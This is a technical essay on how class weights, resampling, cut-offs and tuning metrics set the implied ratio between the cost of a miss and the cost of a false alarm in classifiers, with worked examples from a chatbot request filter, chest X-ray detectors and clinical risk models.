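One in 1,000 requests to the chatbot filter is harmful, so its deployment odds are 1/999. Suppose its makers train it on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, add no loss weight and set the cut-off at 0.5. Then the first two factors in the identity are 1 and the third is 1 divided by 1/999, so R is 999.

When the training data is half harmful and half harmless requests, a score of 0.5 means that a request's features are equally common in both classes. In real traffic, where 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, such a request is as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. The filter flags scores above 0.5, so it flags every request that seems even slightly more likely than average to be harmful.

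Raising the cut-off to 0.9 multiplies R by 1/9, which lowers it to 111. Only one in 112 requests that score exactly 0.9 is harmful. Someone who read the score as a probability would wrongly conclude that this filter flags a request only when it is at least 90% likely to be harmful, which would imply an R of 1/9.

Suppose another company uses the same model, with the cut-off back at 0.5, on traffic where 5% of requests are harmful. The deployment odds are 1/19, so R is 19. The model and its error rates haven't changed, but each marginal request is now far more likely to be harmful.

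Finally, suppose the makers train on data with the same share of harmful requests as in deployment, again with no class weight and a cut-off of 0.5. The training odds then equal the deployment odds, so R is 1.

The table shows the results of these set-ups for a million requests, assuming the model bases its scores on a measure of suspicion that is normally distributed in each class, with means two standard deviations apart.

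| Training share | Cut-off | Base rate | R | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.1% | 999 | 841 of 1,000 | 158,500 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.1% | 111 | 461 of 1,000 | 17,900 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 5% | 19 | 42,100 of 50,000 | 150,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.1% | 1 | 7 of 1,000 | 4 |

All four filters are equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The first and last rows differ only in the mix of training data, which changes R by a factor of 999.

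### Elkan's two theorems

Engineers were already rebalancing training data in 2001, but according to Elkan, nobody had published the general formula for doing it correctly. His paper gives that formula, along with a theorem on changed base rates that he needed to prove it and that is also useful on its own.

Suppose a case has probability p of being positive when it comes from a population with base rate b. What is its probability if it comes from a population with base rate b′ instead? Elkan assumes, as above, that each class looks the same in both populations. In odds, the answer is

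new odds of the case = old odds of the case × (odds for b′ / odds for b).

The proof uses only the likelihood ratio, which is the frequency of the case's features in one class divided by their frequency in the other. One can calculate this ratio from p and b, but not the two frequencies themselves, because there are more unknowns than equations. For example, a score of 0.9 from the half-and-half filter has odds of 9. Multiplying by 1/999 gives odds of 1/111, or a probability of 0.9%. Elkan suggests that engineers who don't yet know the base rate could reasonably train on half-and-half data and convert the probabilities later.

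The rebalancing theorem is for an engineer whose software applies a fixed cut-off p₀ but who wants decisions that correspond to a true probability of p*. The engineer should multiply the number of negative training examples by

[p* / (1 − p*)] × [(1 − p₀) / p₀].

When p₀ is 0.5, the second bracket equals 1 and the first equals 1/R. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Learning in Neural Networks for Misclassification Cost Problems* (2021) extends the theorem to subgroups of samples that share a predicted probability.

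Suppose the makers of the filter want an R of 99 and have a day's traffic to train on, with 1,000 harmful requests and 999,000 harmless ones. They should keep all the harmful requests and one in 99 of the harmless ones, or about 10,090. If they balance the classes by keeping only 1,000 harmless requests, R is 999.

Training examples can be weighted instead of deleted. *mlr Tutorial* (2016), a guide to a machine-learning package, turns the theorem into a weight on the positive class. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, this weight equals R, which is 5 in the tutorial's credit example. The tutorial adds that the theoretical weight may not always be suitable, and shows how to tune it instead. A tuned weight in the code is whatever value performed best, and the code's author may never have thought of it as a cost.

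Elkan stresses that the rebalancing theorem goes from a desired cut-off to a training set. An auditor needs to go the other way, which is possible because each multiplier in the formula corresponds to exactly one p*. Multiplying the negatives by m divides the training odds by m. If the original data had the deployment base rate, then 1/m is the ratio of training odds to deployment odds, and solving the theorem's formula for R gives the accounting identity without the weight. The theorem on changed base rates covers data that never had the deployment base rate, and the argument from the loss function adds the weight.

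Elkan advises against rebalancing with the methods he studied, Bayesian classifiers and decision trees. He recommends training on the data as given and then applying the right cut-off to the estimated probabilities. This also makes auditing easier, because with no weight and equal odds the identity reduces to R = (1 − cut-off) / cut-off, and anyone who knows the cut-off can calculate the ratio.

A year earlier, Margineantu's *When Does Imbalanced Data Require Cost-Sensitive Learning?* (2000) derived a related decision rule that multiplies each class's expected loss by that class's share in deployment divided by its share in training. The derivation assumes that each combination of features is equally common in both populations. That can't generally be true, because if harmful requests become more common, so do requests that look harmful. The rule doesn't need this assumption, since a change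 in how common a combination is affects every class's term by the same factor.

### When nobody knows the base rate

The deployment odds are often the hardest of the four inputs to find. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, address this problem using the example of a case-control study, in which researchers select equal numbers of people with and without a disease. A model trained on these people outputs probabilities that are valid only for a population where half the people have the disease.

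If the analyst knows the new base rate, Elkan's theorem gives the correction. Saerens and colleagues give a version for any number of classes, which multiplies each class's probability by its new share divided by its old share, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

If the analyst doesn't know it, they estimate it from the scores of new, unlabelled cases:

1. Start by assuming that the base rate equals the training share.
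2. Correct every score for the assumed base rate.
3. Average the corrected scores, and use the average as the new assumed base rate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimate stops moving.

This is an instance of the EM (expectation-maximization) algorithm, a method for fitting models when some of the data are missing. In a test on artificial data, Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on 500 cases from each of two classes and applied it to sets of 1,000 cases with different class shares. Five rounds were always enough. When the true share was 20%, the average estimate was 21.4%. When it was 10%, the estimate was 14.7%, compared with 18.1% from an older method that uses the classifier's error rates on the training set.

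The estimates were good enough to improve classification. At a true share of 10%, the proportion of correct decisions rose from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true share would have given. The estimates are less useful for recovering R. A model trained on equal shares of the two classes, with a cut-off of 0.5, has an R of 9 at a base rate of 10%, but an auditor who used the estimate of 14.7% would report 5.8. The estimates also tend to err towards the training share, and an error of a few percentage points would be far larger than a base rate of 1 in 1,000. For rare harms, a labelled random sample of traffic is probably worth its cost.

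Saerens and colleagues also offer a statistical test of whether the class shares have changed. It detected the change in all ten runs at each shifted share they tried, and gave no false positives in the ten runs without a shift.

### Recovering the weight from scores and outcomes

If the gap between scores and true log-odds is constant, an outsider who knows none of this about the training can still measure it from a set of cases with their scores and outcomes. The outsider takes cases with similar scores, finds the share that are positive, and divides the odds of the score by the odds of that share.

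Suppose that 1% of the cases with a score of 0.5 turn out to be positive. The odds of the score are 1, and the odds of the outcome are 1/99. The score overstates the odds by a factor of 99, which reveals a weight of 99 to 1 if the cases have the same class shares as the training data. The same weight leaves traces at every other score:

| Score | Share positive with no weight | With a weight of 9 | With a weight of 99 |
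|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.2% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 92% | 50% |

Caplin and colleagues tested whether real networks follow this pattern. They trained networks to detect pneumonia, using 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from a public dataset with synthetic labels. They weighted positives by β and negatives by 1 − β, and set β to 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, which gives ratios of 1, 9 and 99 to 1. To reduce the randomness of individual training runs, they averaged each image's scores from 80 models that hadn't trained on it.

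They then sorted the images into ten groups by score and plotted the pneumonia rate in each group against the score. This plot is a *calibration curve*. With equal weights, the curve followed the diagonal, so the scores were calibrated. With weights of 9 and 99 to 1, the curves moved away from the diagonal by about as much as the theory predicts. Because the distortion was predictable, a formula with nothing to estimate could undo it:

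corrected score = (1 − β) × score / (β + (1 − 2β) × score).

For a score of 0.5 and a β of 0.99, the formula gives 0.005 / 0.5, or 1%. It divides the odds by the weight. The corrected scores lay close to the diagonal for all the weights. Caplin and colleagues judge the fit by eye, from ten points per curve on logarithmic axes, so their result supports the formula but doesn't show how precisely an auditor could recover an unknown weight. The averaging probably improved the fit, and a single network might follow the theory less closely.

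*Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of medical risk models, reviews simulations of logistic regression in which oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE all strongly inflated the predicted probability of the rare class.

The factor an outsider measures depends on where the outcomes come from. If the cases have the same share of positives as the training data, the factor is the training weight. If they come from deployment, it is the training weight times the ratio of training odds to deployment odds. A factor of 99 measured in deployment could therefore come from a weight of 99 on data with the natural class shares, from unweighted training on half-and-half data when the base rate is 1%, or from some mixture of weighting and resampling. Caplin and colleagues show that the corrections for weighting and for resampling are mathematically equivalent. For instance, balancing data that have ten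 negatives per positive distorts the scores as much as a weight of 10 to 1 does. An auditor who only wants R doesn't have to separate the two effects, because the identity uses their product. With a factor of 99, R is 99 at a cut-off of 0.5 and 11 at a cut-off of 0.9.

Unlike sampling marginal cases, this method can use cases at every score. A logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the score, with the slope fixed at 1, can pool them. The intercept then estimates minus the log of the factor. It's worth also running the regression with the slope left free, because a slope far from 1 means the gap isn't constant and the pooled estimate may be wrong at the cut-off.

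Pooling matters because a single group of cases gives only a rough estimate of the factor. If 10 of 1,000 cases with a score of 0.5 are positive, the 95% Wilson interval for the factor is 54 to 183.

Resampling the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test data hides the displacement, because the test data then have the same artificial share of positives as the training data. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this mistake occurs in 37% of SMOTE applications, based on 300 drawn at random from the literature. Scores can match outcomes perfectly on such test data and still be far too high for real traffic, so an auditor should ask for outcomes that have not been resampled.

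### From class frequency to a statement about harm

Caplin and colleagues took the task in their X-ray experiment from CheXNet, a pneumonia detector that Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues described in 2017. The experiment's positive weight of 0.99 is about the same as CheXNet's, which came from the frequency of pneumonia in the data. Autor and colleagues use the same ratio of 99 to 1 and note that it could reflect the importance of avoiding misses, the rarity of positive examples, or both. The loss function and the implied cost ratio of a detector trained on it are the same in each case.

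Weighting by inverse frequency sets the weight to the number of negatives per positive in the training data. The training odds are the reciprocal of that number, so the two cancel in the identity. At a cut-off of 0.5, what remains is

R = 1 / deployment odds,

which is the number of negatives per positive in deployment. The rarer the positives are, the worse a miss counts. But a disease doesn't become more harmful to its patients by becoming rarer.

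The X-ray data that Autor and colleagues used show how odd the results can be. Suppose a hospital built a separate detector for each of four findings, weighted each by inverse frequency, used a cut-off of 0.5 and saw the same frequencies in its own patients:

| Finding | Share of training images | Implied R |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.3% | 332 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 1.2% | 82 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 2.4% | 41 |
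| Infiltration | 10.5% | 8.5 |

If a false alarm is equally bad for both findings, the hospital would be acting as if a missed pneumonia were eight times as bad as a missed collapsed lung, even if none of its doctors believed that.

A filter trained on natural data flags almost nothing at a cut-off of 0.5, which can look to an engineer like a failure to learn. The engineer balances the classes, often by changing one setting (scikit-learn has a "balanced" option for class weights), and the filter starts catching harmful requests. But as Ling and Sheng explain, class imbalance is only a problem if the two errors have different costs or if the class shares differ between training and use. So an engineer who is unhappy with a filter that flags nothing, on data that match the traffic, already believes that a miss is worse than a false alarm. That belief is a judgement about harm, and probably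 a correct one, but the figure of 999 comes from a count of examples.

Ling and Sheng describe how practitioners sometimes fill in a cost matrix from class frequencies when the costs are unknown. They set the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm equal to the ratio of negatives to positives. Anyone who later reads the code will find a number labelled as a cost and cannot tell from the number alone that nobody estimated the cost.

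Engineers who prefer balanced training can keep it and choose the cut-off to match the ratio they want. For an R of 99, the half-and-half filter needs a cut-off of 0.91 when the base rate is 1 in 1,000, and 0.16 on traffic with a base rate of 5%.

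## When the weight used in training is not the ratio the model acts on

The accounting identity assumes that training reaches the scores that minimize the weighted loss, and that each class looks the same in training and in deployment. The X-ray networks in the 2022 experiment met these assumptions closely enough for their scores to reflect their weights. Other models can depart from them so far that a system with a weight of 99 in its code acts on a ratio near 1.

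### Weights that fade during training

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each from the CIFAR-10 image set. They tried 17 weight settings, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other, and trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Early on, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. The effect then shrank, and by the end most settings produced about the same share of dog labels as training without weights.

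By the end of training, the networks also mostly agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 settings gave a test image the same label. Networks with the same training weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair, because each setting's label was a majority vote of nine networks, but it suggests that by then the training weights affected the labels no more than the random starting points did.

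Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the experiment with weights of up to 128 to 1. After about 230 epochs, the networks labelled half of the cat and dog images as dogs under every weighting, which is the correct share. A classifier that acted on a ratio of 128 should label about 98% of the images as dogs, assuming it was right 82% of the time with equal weights and its scores were normally distributed in each class.

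This happens because a large network can usually fit every training example. According to the identity, a weight multiplies the odds of a positive within each group of training examples that the model cannot distinguish. If the network can distinguish every example, each group contains a single example with odds of either zero or infinity, and multiplying those odds by 99 leaves them unchanged.

Weights matter at first because training takes time to reach this state. Suppose the training data consist of one negative at −1 and one positive at 1, and a model gives position x the log-odds ax + b. With log loss and a weight of w on the positive, the best b is about log(w) / 2 once a is fairly large, which puts the class boundary at about −log(w) / (2a). For a weight of 99, the boundary is at −0.46 when a is 5, −0.23 when a is 10 and −0.02 when a is 100. Once the model classifies both examples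 correctly, increasing a still lowers the loss, so a keeps growing and the boundary moves back toward the midpoint.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove a general version of this for linear models. If a straight boundary can separate the training data, gradient descent converges to the boundary that lies farthest from the nearest examples of both classes, whatever the weights. Convergence is slow. Their bound on the remaining distance is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so halving the bound reached at 1,000 steps takes a million steps in total.

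Their result for neural networks is weaker. It shows only that the margin, which measures how far the worst-placed training example is from being misclassified, approaches the same maximum under any bounded weights. Two networks with equal margins can still classify new cases differently, so the experiments are better evidence that the weights stop affecting decisions.

Weights have a permanent effect if the model cannot separate the training data. Vo compares two models on 1,024 points arranged in two interlocking crescents. Logistic regression can only draw a straight boundary, which cannot separate the crescents, and its boundary still depended on the weights after 10,000 epochs. A small neural network separated the crescents with a curved boundary, and its final predictions did not depend on the weights.

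The weights can have little effect even when the classes overlap. Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, so that no classifier could be right about every new image. The weights still made little difference in the end, because the networks memorized the wrong labels too.

### What keeps a weight in force

Stopping training early is the simplest way to keep the effect of class weights from fading. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize whether two sentences mean the same thing. Engineers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights, its share of positive predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. Class weights therefore probably still affect language models after fine-tuning of ordinary length. However, this evidence comes from one small model on one task, and an auditor can't use it to determine how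 much of the weights' effect remains at a given epoch.

L2 regularization, which adds a penalty for large parameters to the loss, also preserved some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Xu and colleagues explain that the effect fades because the parameters can grow without limit, which a strong L2 penalty or early stopping prevents and dropout does not.

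Batch normalization, which rescales the signals between a network's layers, also preserved some of the weights' effect in one type of network. Removing it made the effect fade as usual. Byrd and Lipton are unsure why.

These results are a problem for anyone who wants to set R through the weight. An engineer who trains for longer, or reduces the penalty because the model seems too cautious, may also change how much a miss counts. Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose the penalty so that the weight has the intended effect, but they don't have an answer.

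Unlike weighting, deleting examples had a lasting effect. Networks trained with some of the cats or dogs removed labelled more test images as the larger class. According to the identity, weighting the loss to compensate should cancel the effect of the deletion, but it did not restore the balance. Vo found the same on these images, and adding an L2 penalty didn't help. On the crescents, weighting did correct for deleted examples, even in the neural network.

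### Deleting, copying and inventing examples

The clinical study *Tipping the Balance* lets us test the identity directly on patient data. It covers ten datasets with 605,842 patients and compares training on the original data with three ways of balancing the classes: randomly deleting negatives, randomly copying positives, and creating synthetic positives with SMOTE. It also reports each model's calibration intercept, which conventionally comes from the kind of regression described in the previous section.

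Raising e to the power of minus the intercept gives roughly the number of negatives per positive among patients who score 0.5, which is R for a system with a cut-off of 0.5. By the identity, R should be about 1 for the original data and, after balancing, equal to the number of negatives per positive in the original data.

| Outcome and model | R expected after balancing | Original data | Negatives deleted | Positives copied | SMOTE |
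|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 8.0 | 0.95 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 6.2 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 24 | 1.2 | 31 | 26 | 6.1 |
| Elevated ketones, TabPFN | 3.6 | 0.93 | 3.7 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 21 | 1.1 | 24 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

(XGBoost and gradient boosting combine many decision trees. TabPFN is a pretrained model for tables of data.)

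Deleting negatives gave roughly the expected ratio in all five cases. Copying positives did so in three, but R was far too low for the last two models. Copies act as extra weight, so the same fading may occur in models flexible enough to memorize patients. SMOTE gave the expected ratio only for logistic regression.

Some other models in the study don't fit the pattern. A logistic regression for cardiovascular death had an intercept of −3.30 on the original, unbalanced data, which implies an R of 27. An auditor who relied on the training records would also get R wrong for this model.

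Liu found a similar difference in experiments with random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets. Expected calibration error, the average gap between scores and actual frequencies across ten score bands, was 0.052 on the original data, 0.058 with balanced class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 after deleting negatives.

On the most unbalanced dataset, with 70 negatives per positive, balanced weights raised the error only from 0.008 to 0.009. If the weights had shifted the scores as theory predicts, typical scores would have been far too high. Liu concludes that the harm comes from altering the data, but in theory weights should distort the scores just as much. A better explanation, at least for the forests, is that their trees could keep splitting until each leaf held a single class, and weights can't change the proportions in such a leaf.

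Deleting negatives from the same dataset raised the error to 0.395. Liu attributes most of the increase to the tiny training set, because a control model trained on an equally small sample did just as badly. But the control sample was also balanced, so it had the same distorted class shares. A model that learned only those shares would give every case a score of about 0.5, and with 1.4% positives its error would be 0.49. The distorted shares alone could therefore explain the result.

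Liu also tried to undo SMOTE with the standard correction for changed class shares. With gradient boosting, the correction raised the error from 0.090 to 0.096. Isotonic regression, which learns a rising curve from scores to frequencies on held-out data, lowered it to 0.026. For evidence that the class-share correction works after random deletion, Liu relies on a 2015 paper by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues.

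The averages are weaker evidence against the correction than they look. Gradient boosting had an error of 0.082 even without resampling, and no correction for class shares could have removed that part of the error. The "adult" dataset on incomes gives stronger evidence. SMOTE left an error of only 0.035 on it, and the correction raised the error to 0.082, which suggests that it adjusted for an inflation that had not occurred.

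Liu hypothesizes that SMOTE changes what positives look like, so the correction's assumption fails. For example, *Tipping the Balance* points out that interpolating between two patients can produce impossible values for categorical measurements. A tree might learn to identify synthetic patients by these values, such as a 0.4 where married is coded 1 and unmarried 0, and then barely change the scores of real patients. This would explain both the low ratios in the table and the failed correction, but neither study tests it.

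SMOTE can still inflate risks, as it did for logistic regression. *Tipping the Balance* cites simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025) in which balancing led several types of model to overestimate risk, and standard recalibration didn't fully correct the estimates. Liu's better results with isotonic regression came from five datasets, so recalibration is worth trying but needs checking on new cases.

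Across the clinical datasets, balancing typically lowered the chance of ranking a random positive above a random negative by 0.002 to 0.01. *Tipping the Balance* recommends training on the original data and moving the cut-off. Intharah and colleagues reach a similar view after reviewing 25 years of work on SMOTE. They note that its gains shrink when researchers use strong models and tuned cut-offs, and they want new variants to be tested against those simpler remedies.

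### Weighting changes what a model learns

Weighting can also leave a model worse at telling the classes apart, even when the model acts on the ratio set by the weight. Autor and colleagues tested this with X-ray networks and with image models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In each task, they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other. They trained five models with the weights and five without, then adjusted the unweighted models' scores by the formula for a weight of 99. They compared the two groups on the weighted loss, the quantity that weighted training is designed to minimize.

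| Class with the extra weight | Loss after weighted training | Loss after later adjustment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cats (10 classes) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple trees (100 classes) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

Unweighted training with the adjustment did better on average than weighted training in every task. In every task except infiltration, its worst run beat the best weighted run. Without the adjustment, unweighted training did worse than weighted training.

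Later adjustment improved decisions less than it improved scores. Autor and colleagues also scored each model's final choices by the weighted value of its correct classifications. Later adjustment raised this value by 5.8% for pneumonia and 2.3% for pneumothorax, made no difference on average for cardiomegaly and infiltration, and raised it by less than 1% on the two image sets. The adjustment therefore matters more to someone who needs the scores for several purposes than to someone who needs only one yes-or-no decision.

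Autor and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing how a loss function determines the score a model should give, based on the information it has, from how much it rewards the model for learning more. A heavy weight can set the right scores but reduce the reward for learning. With a weight of 99, a model should give a score of 0.98 to a case with a 30% chance of being positive and 0.996 to one with a 70% chance. These scores are so close that learning to tell the two cases apart does little to reduce the loss.

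Whether weighting weakens the incentive depends on the probabilities involved. Suppose all cases look alike at first, and the model then learns a feature that splits them into two equal groups with different shares of positives:

| Share of positives before | Shares after the split | Fall in unweighted log loss | Fall in log loss with a weight of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% and 70% | 11.9% | 6.0% |
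| 1% | 0.5% and 1.5% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| 0.3% | 0.15% and 0.45% | 1.9% | 4.4% |

The weight halves the benefit of learning when positives are common and more than doubles it when they are rare. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the marginal incentive is higher at extreme probabilities, and that weighting might therefore help in some settings. But pneumonia was present in only 0.3% of their training images, so the two-class version of their theory doesn't explain why weighting hurt there. The reason may be that the networks had to distinguish many findings at once, and a large weight on pneumonia makes learning about the others less valuable.

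Noise is another possible explanation. When a few examples carry most of the weight, a model effectively learns from a smaller sample. By the usual formula for effective sample size, a weight of 99 on 0.3% of the images leaves the equivalent of 5.5% of the data. Autor and colleagues consider a related statistical argument, that unweighted estimates are more precise, but reject it because unweighted training would then win even without the adjustment. This objection isn't convincing, because unadjusted scores are fitted to the unweighted loss and so can lose on the weighted loss however precise they are.

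Lower quality and a wrong ratio are separate problems for an auditor. A network can learn less because of the weights used in training and still act on an R of 99. Its ROC curve is then lower than it could be, and the operator gets more misses, more false alarms or both at the same ratio.

### When weighting helps

Bach and colleagues in 2005 and Dmochowski and colleagues in 2010 argued that weighting in training can work better than moving the cut-off when the model family is too simple to represent the true probabilities. Byrd and Lipton give the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. The line can't fit the whole curve, so the weights determine where it fits badly.

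The splits in the last table show why this can matter. Suppose 90% of cases have a 1% chance of being positive and the other 10% have a 50% chance. A model can already tell these two groups apart, but it is too simple to make more than one further split. It can split the likely group into cases with chances of 30% and 70%, or the unlikely group into cases with chances of 0.5% and 1.5%.

Without weights, splitting the likely group lowers the average loss by 0.0082, while splitting the unlikely group lowers it by only 0.0012, so the model splits the likely group. If R is 99, the right cut-off is 1%, so the system flags that whole group before and after the split, and no decision changes.

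With a weight of 99, splitting the unlikely group is better (0.061 versus 0.017). The system can then let through the cases with a 0.5% chance. Per 10,000 cases, this avoids about 4,478 false alarms but adds 22.5 misses, for a net benefit equal to avoiding 2,250 false alarms. No cut-off could achieve this with the unweighted model, because that model never learned to separate these cases from the rest of the group.

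A flexible model with enough data can make both splits, so it doesn't need the weight and may suffer from the noise. This reconciles the older results with those of Autor and colleagues. An engineer can't choose between the methods by model type alone, because even a large network may be too simple for a hard task or have too little data. The engineer can instead train both ways, set each cut-off for the same R, and compare total costs on held-out cases.

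If the costs are close, moving the cut-off has the advantage of letting the operator change R later without retraining. Autor and colleagues cite Vanderschueren and colleagues (2022), who found that including the costs at all matters more than whether they are included in training or in the decision.

### Focal loss and label smoothing

Some training methods change the relation between scores and R without any class weight. Xu and colleagues note that *focal loss* reduces the importance of examples the model already classifies well. For a positive example with score s, the loss is −(1 − s)^γ × log(s), and for a negative one it is −s^γ × log(1 − s). Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary log loss. *Label smoothing* replaces the labels 1 and 0 with less extreme targets, such as 0.95 and 0.05.

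Both methods pull scores towards 0.5. Finding the score that minimizes each loss for a given probability shows what this does to the implied ratio:

| Cut-off | R with log loss | R with focal loss, γ = 2 | R with smoothed labels (0.95 and 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 9.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 41 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 380 | 17 |

Neither method changes the ratio at a cut-off of 0.5, because both treat the classes symmetrically. At a cut-off of 0.1, an auditor who ignored the focal loss would report a ratio of 9 for a system that acts on a ratio of 380. With the smoothed labels, a cut-off below 0.05 would flag everything. These values are for a model that reaches the optimum, which a real network may not do.

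### Checking the weight on file

An auditor can test for all these problems by comparing the factor by which the scores should overstate the odds, given the training record, with the factor estimated by regressing outcomes on scores in a held-out sample that has not been resampled. The sample has to be held out because a network that has memorized its training data gives near-perfect scores on that data. Autor and colleagues describe essentially the same comparison for checking whether a model's actual objective matches the one its behaviour implies.

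For the clinical model that predicts death within 48 hours, the expected factor after copying positives is 21, but the measured factor is about 2.5. Relying on the training record alone would therefore overstate R by a factor of eight. A low measured factor suggests fading or, if the engineers used SMOTE, synthetic positives that barely affected the scores of real cases. A regression slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, as they often are after overfitting, and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate, as with focal loss. In either case, the auditor should count positives near the cut-off instead.

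A faded weight is easy to detect by labelling a random sample of marginal requests. Suppose a filter has a recorded weight of 99, natural class shares and a cut-off of 0.5. If the weight is fully in force, about one in 100 marginal requests is harmful, and a random sample of 20 would include three or more harmful ones only about once in 1,000 samples. If the weight has faded completely, about ten of the 20 would be harmful. An auditor who finds eight can estimate R at 1.5, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 3.6, and rule out 99.

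## Ratios built into default cut-offs and tuning metrics

Tuning the cut-off after training can override the training weight. Suppose an engineer trains a filter with a weight of 99, then searches held-out data for the cut-off with the highest accuracy. If the weight has only inflated the scores, the search will find a higher cut-off, and the filter will make the same decisions as it would have without the weight, so its R is 1. An auditor therefore needs to know which ratio is implied by the metric in a tuning script or, if there was no tuning, by the default cut-off.

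Any metric that combines both kinds of error trades them off at some rate R, the number of extra false alarms that would cancel the benefit of one extra catch. At the metric's best cut-off, small shifts in the cut-off don't change the metric's value, so the cases right at the cut-off contain R negatives for every positive.

### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. A false alarm lowers it by as much as a catch raises it, so R is 1, and the best cut-off for calibrated scores is 0.5. Flores and colleagues point out that a court that maximized accuracy would treat wrongful release and wrongful imprisonment as equally bad. In prostate cancer screening, they say, maximizing accuracy treats the erectile dysfunction that treatment can cause as half as bad as death. R is still 1 in this case, because their cost model assumes that treated men suffer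 the side effect whether or not they have cancer. Compared with the correct decision, a miss and a false alarm therefore each add half the harm of death.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. With 100 positives and 9,900 negatives, one extra catch raises the first rate by 1/100 and one extra false alarm lowers the second by 1/9,900. It takes 99 false alarms to cancel a catch. In general,

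R = (1 − base rate) / base rate,

which is also the ratio that inverse-frequency weights give at a cut-off of 0.5. The Youden index and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic imply the same ratio, since both are balanced accuracy on a different scale.

In *Measuring classifier performance*, Hand (2009) calls both equal costs and costs inversely proportional to class size almost certainly inappropriate, because people choose them for convenience without considering how serious the errors are in the particular problem.

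F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. It equals twice the number of catches divided by the number of flags plus the number of positives. Suppose a filter flags 100 cases and catches 32 of 100 positives, so its F1 is 64/200, or 0.32. One more catch adds 2 to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, and one more false alarm adds 1 to the denominator only. After one more catch, it takes 5.25 more false alarms to bring F1 back to 0.32, because 66/206.25 is 0.32. The general formula is

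R = (2 − F1) / F1,

where F1 is the highest value the model can reach. On calibrated scores, the best cut-off is half that value.

This ratio depends on how good the model is. A model with a best F1 of 0.8 gets an R of 1.5, and a model with a best F1 of 0.2 gets an R of 9. If engineers improve the weaker model until it matches the stronger one, they cut the weight of a miss by a factor of six, although each miss does as much harm as before. F1 can never give an R below 1. Engineers who care more about misses sometimes use F2, but its ratio also depends on how good the model is. F2 gives R = (5 − F2) / F2, or 5.25 at a best F2 of 0.8.

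The table shows several rules applied to the earlier example with normally distributed scores and a base rate of 1%. Counts are per 10,000 cases, for a model whose class means are two standard deviations (SD) apart.

| Rule for setting the cut-off | Caught (of 100) | False alarms | R at 1 SD | R at 2 SD | R at 3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest F1 | 32 | 67 | 20 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
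| Flag 1% of cases | 32 | 68 | 15.5 | 5.3 | 2.9 |
| False positive rate of 1% | 37 | 99 | 15.9 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| False positive rate of 5% | 64 | 495 | 32 | 27 | 64 |
| Highest balanced accuracy | 84 | 1,571 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| True positive rate of 95% | 95 | 3,576 | 311 | 360 | 153 |

With a single model, R ranges from 1 to 360 depending on a line in a configuration file.

The ratios for accuracy and F1 hold only if the tuning data have the deployment base rate. If an engineer tunes the cut-off on a benchmark with equal numbers of positives and negatives, then deploys the system where 1% of cases are positive, each marginal positive comes with 99 times as many negatives in deployment as on the benchmark. Tuning for accuracy then gives an R of 99 in deployment, and tuning for F1 gives about 149 if the maximum F1 on the benchmark is 0.8. Balanced accuracy picks the same operating point regardless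 of the class shares in the tuning data, so its R in deployment is 99 whether the tuning data are balanced or have the deployment base rate.

### Fixed error rates and review budgets

In medical diagnosis and fraud detection, a popular alternative is to fix one of the two error rates and report the other. Anagnostopoulos, Hand and Adams (2024), in *Measuring classification performance*, say that people often fix either the true positive rate or the true negative rate at 0.95. In the table, these two conventions give ratios of 360 and 27 for the same model.

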